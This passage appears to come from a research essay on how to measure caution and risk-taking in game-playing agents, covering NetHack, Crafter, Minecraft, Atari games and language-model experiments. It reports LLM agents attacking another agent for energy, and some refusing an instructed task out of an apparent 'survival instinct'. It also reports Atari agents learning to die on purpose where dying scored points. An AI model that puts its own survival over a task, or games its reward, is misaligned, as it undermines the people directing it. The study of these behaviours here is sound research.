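| NetHack, Küttler and colleagues' tasks | Death, leaving the dungeon or finishing the task | The hero and spent supplies | Future reward only | Points not yet earned | Length of life, causes of death |
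| NetHack Challenge | Death, leaving or quitting | The hero and spent supplies | Varied by team | Points not yet earned, if they could move the median | How games ended |
| NetHack, BALROG | Death, leaving or a step limit | The hero and spent supplies | No training on the game | Further progress only | None |
| NetHack, five lives in *PRO-LONG* | Death, leaving or 20,000 actions, in each life | The hero and supplies, but not the log | No training on the game | One of five chances to raise the best score | None |
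| Crafter, standard reward | Death or 10,000 steps | The character | 0.9 plus future achievements | Further achievements only | None from Hafner |
| Crafter, with Park and colleagues' penalty | Death or 10,000 steps | The character | 10.9 plus future achievements | Further achievements only | Length of life |
| Minecraft, Yi and colleagues' one-hour task | One hour of game time | Time, and items not picked up again | No training on the game | Time, since the clock runs while the character is dead | Not part of the score |
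| Minecraft, Yi and colleagues' single stages | Success, first death or a time limit | The attempt | No training on the game | The whole attempt | Deaths and their causes |
| TextQuests, with restoring | 500 steps | Steps | No training on the game | A few steps | None |

Only the single-stage Minecraft tests count a death as a failure. In every other row, a death leaves the score unchanged and only stops the character from adding to it. Training and scoring differ most in Crafter with the added penalty. Most of the language models had no training on the game, so researchers can change how much a death counts against them only through the instructions and the rules of the test.

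### Equal scores from a fighter and an avoider

Even complete figures for scores and lifespans would not show which agents were careful. Suppose half the monsters in a dungeon are weak and half are strong, they appear in random order, and each kill earns 10 points. One agent, the fighter, attacks every monster and has a 5% chance of dying in each fight. The other, the avoider, has the same 5% chance of dying against a weak monster but would have a 30% chance against a strong one. It walks away from strong monsters, which is always safe in this dungeon.

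| | Fighter | Avoider |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dying in a fight with a weak monster | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of dying in a fight with a strong monster | 5% | 30% |
| Strong monsters attacked | All | None |
| Average score | 190 | 190 |
| Average number of monsters met in a life | 20 | 40 |

Each agent wins an average of 0.95/0.05 = 19 fights before losing one and dying. Both have the same chance of getting any given score, so extra runs, medians and best-of-five scores can't tell them apart. Their lifespans differ, but the weaker player lives longer, meeting twice as many monsters before it dies. A program that stays on an easy level is an extreme case of the avoider.

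The avoider is right to walk away from a strong monster, because it can expect 190 points if it leaves and only 0.7 × (10 + 190) = 140 if it attacks. The fighter can expect 0.95 × (10 + 190) = 190 points if it attacks, the same as if it leaves, so attacking isn't reckless for it.

Researchers could tell the two agents apart by making this one decision for them. If both had to attack everything, the fighter would still average 190 points, but the avoider would drop to 47. If both had to leave strong monsters alone, both would average 190. Avoidance therefore adds 143 points to the avoider's average and nothing to the fighter's. A harness with ready-made skills for fighting and escaping, like that of Cupiał and colleagues, would make this test fairly easy to run.

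An agent can also average 190 points by gambling, for example by earning 1,900 in one run out of ten and nothing in the rest. Reporting the average beside the best-of-k score helps identify the gambler, whose expected best-of-five score would be about 780, compared with about 440 for both the fighter and the avoider. The two scores still don't distinguish the fighter from the avoider.

### Changing the price of death

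When the same agent plays the same game under different penalties for dying, its abilities and the game's dangers stay fixed, so a consistent change in its play is a response to the penalty. In the dungeon with a safe and a deep level, consider a character with 20 turns left that must pick one level and stay there. The deep level earns 64 points on average and kills the character 64% of the time, while the safe level earns 36 points and kills it 18% of the time. The two levels are equally good when the penalty for dying is about 60 points. An agent that maximises its average result should therefore choose the deep level at a penalty of 30 and the safe level at a penalty of 90. If it chooses the safe level at 30, it is either averse to risk or wrong about the odds.

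A language model can read the penalty in its instructions, but a trained agent has to learn from each penalty, and that learning may also change its skill. In Crafter, the penalty of 10 greatly lengthened the imitators' lives but also improved their achievement scores, so that comparison does not separate caution from skill. One remedy would be to train a single agent on many penalties and show it which one currently applies, much as Pardo and colleagues showed their agents the time left.

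Older experiments with Atari games changed the penalty for dying more crudely. Many of these games give the player several lives, and researchers can end a training episode at the first lost life or only when the game is over. If the episode ends at a lost life, the agent loses all the reward it expected afterwards, even though the real game goes on.

*Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017) compared the two rules in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and in Seaquest, where running into a shark costs a life. In Breakout, the agent that treated a lost life as the end of the game improved much faster, but the other agent reached similar scores, with more variation, about halfway through training. In Seaquest, the first agent did significantly better throughout. The comparison reports scores but not lives lost, so it can't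 show how much of the gain came from dying less.

Breakout is also a poor game for separating caution from skill, because an agent both survives and scores by keeping the ball in play. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, point out that an agent can score highly there if its only reward is one point for every step it stays alive. In NetHack, the same reward would favour an agent that waited near the surface with plenty of food.

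*Observe and Look Further* (2018) claims that ending a training episode when the agent loses a life "naturally makes the agent risk averse". The added caution is instrumental, because the rule gives the agent more to lose. According to *Dopamine* (2018), the rule improves results in some simpler games but hurts them in others because the agent can't learn what really follows a lost life.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) notes that some researchers trained agents with a signal for lost lives and then tested them on whole games, so losing a life had worse consequences in training than in the test. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) compares agents trained with and without this signal on three games and concludes that their results are not comparable. These researchers mostly treated the consequences of losing a life as a nuisance to standardise. The same runs would have tested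 caution if lost lives had been counted as well as points.

Agents still have a reason to avoid dying when the signal that an episode has ended is removed. Burda and colleagues removed it for agents that were rewarded only for reaching situations they couldn't predict. The agents still avoided dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they already knew well. Researchers studying the penalty for dying therefore have to consider everything that follows a death.

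Even a very large penalty for dying doesn't guarantee safe play. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports that such a penalty in the game Road Runner reduced deaths but didn't eliminate them, and that agents trained without the penalty learned to die on purpose where dying earned points. When the penalty exceeds anything the agent could gain, a death is better evidence of poor learning or control than of a taste for risk.

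The simplest experiment for language models is to change only what the model is told about death, as suggested for Minecraft's hardcore mode. BALROG and *PRO-LONG* differ in their warnings, but they also used different models and harnesses, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of a warning. The prompt in *Playing With AI* (2026), a test on Zork, lists the save and restore commands and warns that the dark underground is dangerous, so a model that lights its lamp there may simply be following advice.

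A limited search found no experiment in NetHack, Crafter, Minecraft or text adventures that changed only this instruction. The only experiment it found in these games that varied the penalty for death was the one with the Crafter experts.

Some evidence from a simpler game suggests that one sentence can change how an agent plays. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put two agents with little energy next to each other in a world without food, where each could kill the other for its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, but in only 17% after the researchers added "You are a player in a simulation game." Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the trials with or without the sentence. The published percentages and spreads fit six trials per condition, which would mean GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. A difference that large would arise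 by chance about 8% of the time. The added sentence didn't change the rules about death, so a full test should also include a control sentence of similar length that is unrelated to danger.

### Choices from the same position

The chance of dying per turn means little unless agents face similar situations. In *Eden* (2021), a survival game for training agents, the limit on how much food and water a character could hold was set at 100, 150 or 300. Larger reserves made survival easier, but they also let characters live for a long time while making unreasonable decisions.

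Researchers can match situations closely by starting every agent from the same position, as suggested for text adventures. In NetHack, they could replay a recorded run until a troll appears and then give the agent control. The hazard from that point depends on both what the agent chooses and how well it carries out that choice. A second set of trials in which every agent has to fight would measure fighting skill alone.

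Counting deaths is a slow way to measure either prudence or skill. Researchers would need about 900 trials per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 5% and a 2.5% risk of death. Comparing agents' choices takes far fewer trials, because an agent either retreats or fights in every one. A useful measure is how often an agent retreats when retreat is actually possible, and at what health.

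*Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) records such a decision in a role-playing game. The agent had beaten one wave of bandits and used up its healing potion when a second wave arrived. It started trying to flee with 42 of its 110 health points left, escaped on the fourth attempt with 5, and went back to a castle to look for supplies. Judged only by its final health, the agent would seem to have fled when almost dead, but it decided to flee with 38% of its health left. Researchers should therefore record health at the first attempt to escape. One fight in one run can't show whether the agent would usually retreat at that point.

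Whether an agent retreats also depends on how dangerous it thinks the fight is. An agent that underestimates a troll may fight it even if it is unwilling to take big risks. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) tries to separate this belief from attitude to risk by fitting a curve that relates each model's belief about a risk to its decision. If two models see the same danger and only one goes ahead, they differ in their attitude to risk. The study tested six models on three tasks, and all but Grok 4 kept the same order of risk attitude across the tasks.

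What a model says is an imperfect measure of what it believes. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), players pay into a shared fund to avoid a possible loss. Three models almost always said that paying nothing was better when the risk of loss was 10%, and mostly said the opposite at 90%, but their payments barely changed. The study suggests looking at payments when the risk is zero and even a strongly risk-averse player has nothing to protect itself from. The same check would work in a dungeon. An agent that retreats as often from monsters it knows are harmless as from dangerous ones is not responding to danger.

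Researchers should also match positions on the time left and everything the agent stands to lose. The assistant example of Jarne Ornia and colleagues has a third answer, asking for more detail, which always gains 1 point. An agent that put survival first would choose it. An agent that ignored all possible losses would choose the extreme answer, but so would a plain maximiser with 10 points left and one answer to give. To tell the maximiser from the agent that ignores losses, researchers would have to repeat the choice with a larger reserve, because at 100 points the maximiser prefers the moderate answer.

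### Paying for safety

Retreating is evidence of prudence only if the agent gives something up by doing it. Masumori and Ikegami came close to testing this when they told agents to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. The path was safe in one condition and crossed a poison zone in the other, where the agents read that stepping into the zone would soon kill them.

| Model | Complied, safe path | Complied, poison | Average hesitation, safe path | Average hesitation, poison |
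|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% | 0.0 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33% | 9.3 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Hesitation here counts sideways moves and other steps that didn't take the agent north. The safe path, which had no poison, is a useful control. GPT-4o hesitated only when it faced poison, but GPT-4o-mini hesitated almost as much on the safe path, so most of its apparent caution probably came from difficulty with the task.

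Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as a survival instinct that overrides the task. However, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 6.7 for northward progress in the poison condition, compared with 14.0 and 12.7 on the safe path. The poison probably killed them before they reached the treasure. If so, an agent that refused lost nothing by refusing. A better test would offer a poison zone that kills 30% of the time and a safe detour that uses up most of the steps.

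*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which a player repeatedly picks one of nine locations to look for food. Locations further out yield more but carry a higher risk of capture by a predator, which the player has to learn from experience. A captured player loses a fixed amount and continues the game. The table shows results from the second half of 120 trials played alone. The last two rows are for agents whose prompts gave them a cautious or a bold personality.

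| Player | Average location | Captured | Average reward per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.9 | 33% | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.3 | 24% | 11.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, cautious | 3.1 | 15% | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, bold | 7.2 | 58% | 14.7 |

The people and the unprompted model earned almost the same, but predators caught the people more often. Okada and colleagues recorded every choice of location, so the difference in exposure to danger shows in the decisions as well as in the results.

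The bold agents earned the most. Since capture didn't end the game, the other players didn't need to stay close to home to keep playing, and their caution lowered their average reward. That looks like true risk aversion, unless they had misjudged the odds. Okada and colleagues also fitted a model of choice with separate terms for risk preference and speed of learning. By their estimates, the unprompted model was slightly more cautious than people on average and learned faster, though the individual values overlapped widely. The cautious and bold rows also show that a prompt can easily create an attitude that an observer might attribute to the model itself.

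*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures attitudes to risk with a task that requires almost no skill. A model chooses between a guaranteed number of tokens and a gamble over tokens. These choices give its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount it values as highly as the gamble. The benchmark also tests whether choices change when the tokens stand for something else, such as computer processors for the model or money for a person.

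These experiments measure attitudes to risk in small, clear choices. A limited search found no study that also tested the same models in one of the four games to see whether the more risk-averse ones retreated earlier. Without such a study, a model's certainty equivalent is weak evidence of how it would respond to a dangerous opponent in a game, such as a troll.

### Supplies at death and new dungeons

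The items a character still carries when it dies can reveal mistakes that the score doesn't show. A NetHack hero who dies in a fight while carrying three known healing potions probably failed to use them in time. But a hero with an empty pack may have used everything well, wasted it, or never picked anything up. A large stock at death can also come from sensible saving, such as keeping a can of grease for Medusa's island. It is more useful to count the items that could have prevented the death and compare that number with all the similar items the hero had found. A limited search found no such count for any of the four games.

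Giving an agent another life on a new seed, as suggested for *PRO-LONG*, would show whether it learns something general from a fatal mistake. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) warns that an apparent gain from experience in Minecraft can come from a tool the agent still carries, a world it has already changed or a different starting place. A fair test there would therefore reset everything except the agent's memory.

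An agent that died in NetHack after hitting a floating eye might leave floating eyes alone in a new dungeon. That would show only that it had learned something useful about one monster. To test for broader caution, researchers would have to check whether it also became more careful around unfamiliar monsters without avoiding harmless ones.

### The case for ordinary scores

The best argument for doing without these measurements is that a long enough game tests prudence by itself. An agent that took a gamble with a 1% chance of death every 100 turns, and faced no other danger, would survive 30,000 turns of NetHack only about 5% of the time. Its chance of winning ten games in a row, the standard that Küttler and colleagues set, would be less than one in a trillion. An agent that met this standard would have to avoid such gambles or be strong enough that they were no longer dangerous, and someone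 who only wants a winning agent might not care which.

Current agents don't play for long enough for this argument to apply to them, though it is convincing for agents that win repeatedly. The agents with a log in *PRO-LONG* took about 5,000 actions per life, and none of them won. If each action took one turn, the gambler in the example would survive a life of that length 61% of the time, and would survive at least one of five such lives 99% of the time. The gambler would also keep the progress made in the lives that ended early. Luck can affect the results just as much in runs of 500 commands in a text adventure or one hour in Minecraft.

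A longer game doesn't help if the player can come back, as the Gemini team's Minecraft win with 605 deaths shows.

Repeated wins in NetHack would also not show where an agent's prudence came from. AutoAscend's caution was written into its code, and a winning language model's caution might come from a harness that blocks risky actions or from a prompt full of advice. Researchers could test for this by removing those protections one at a time and counting how often the agent still won.
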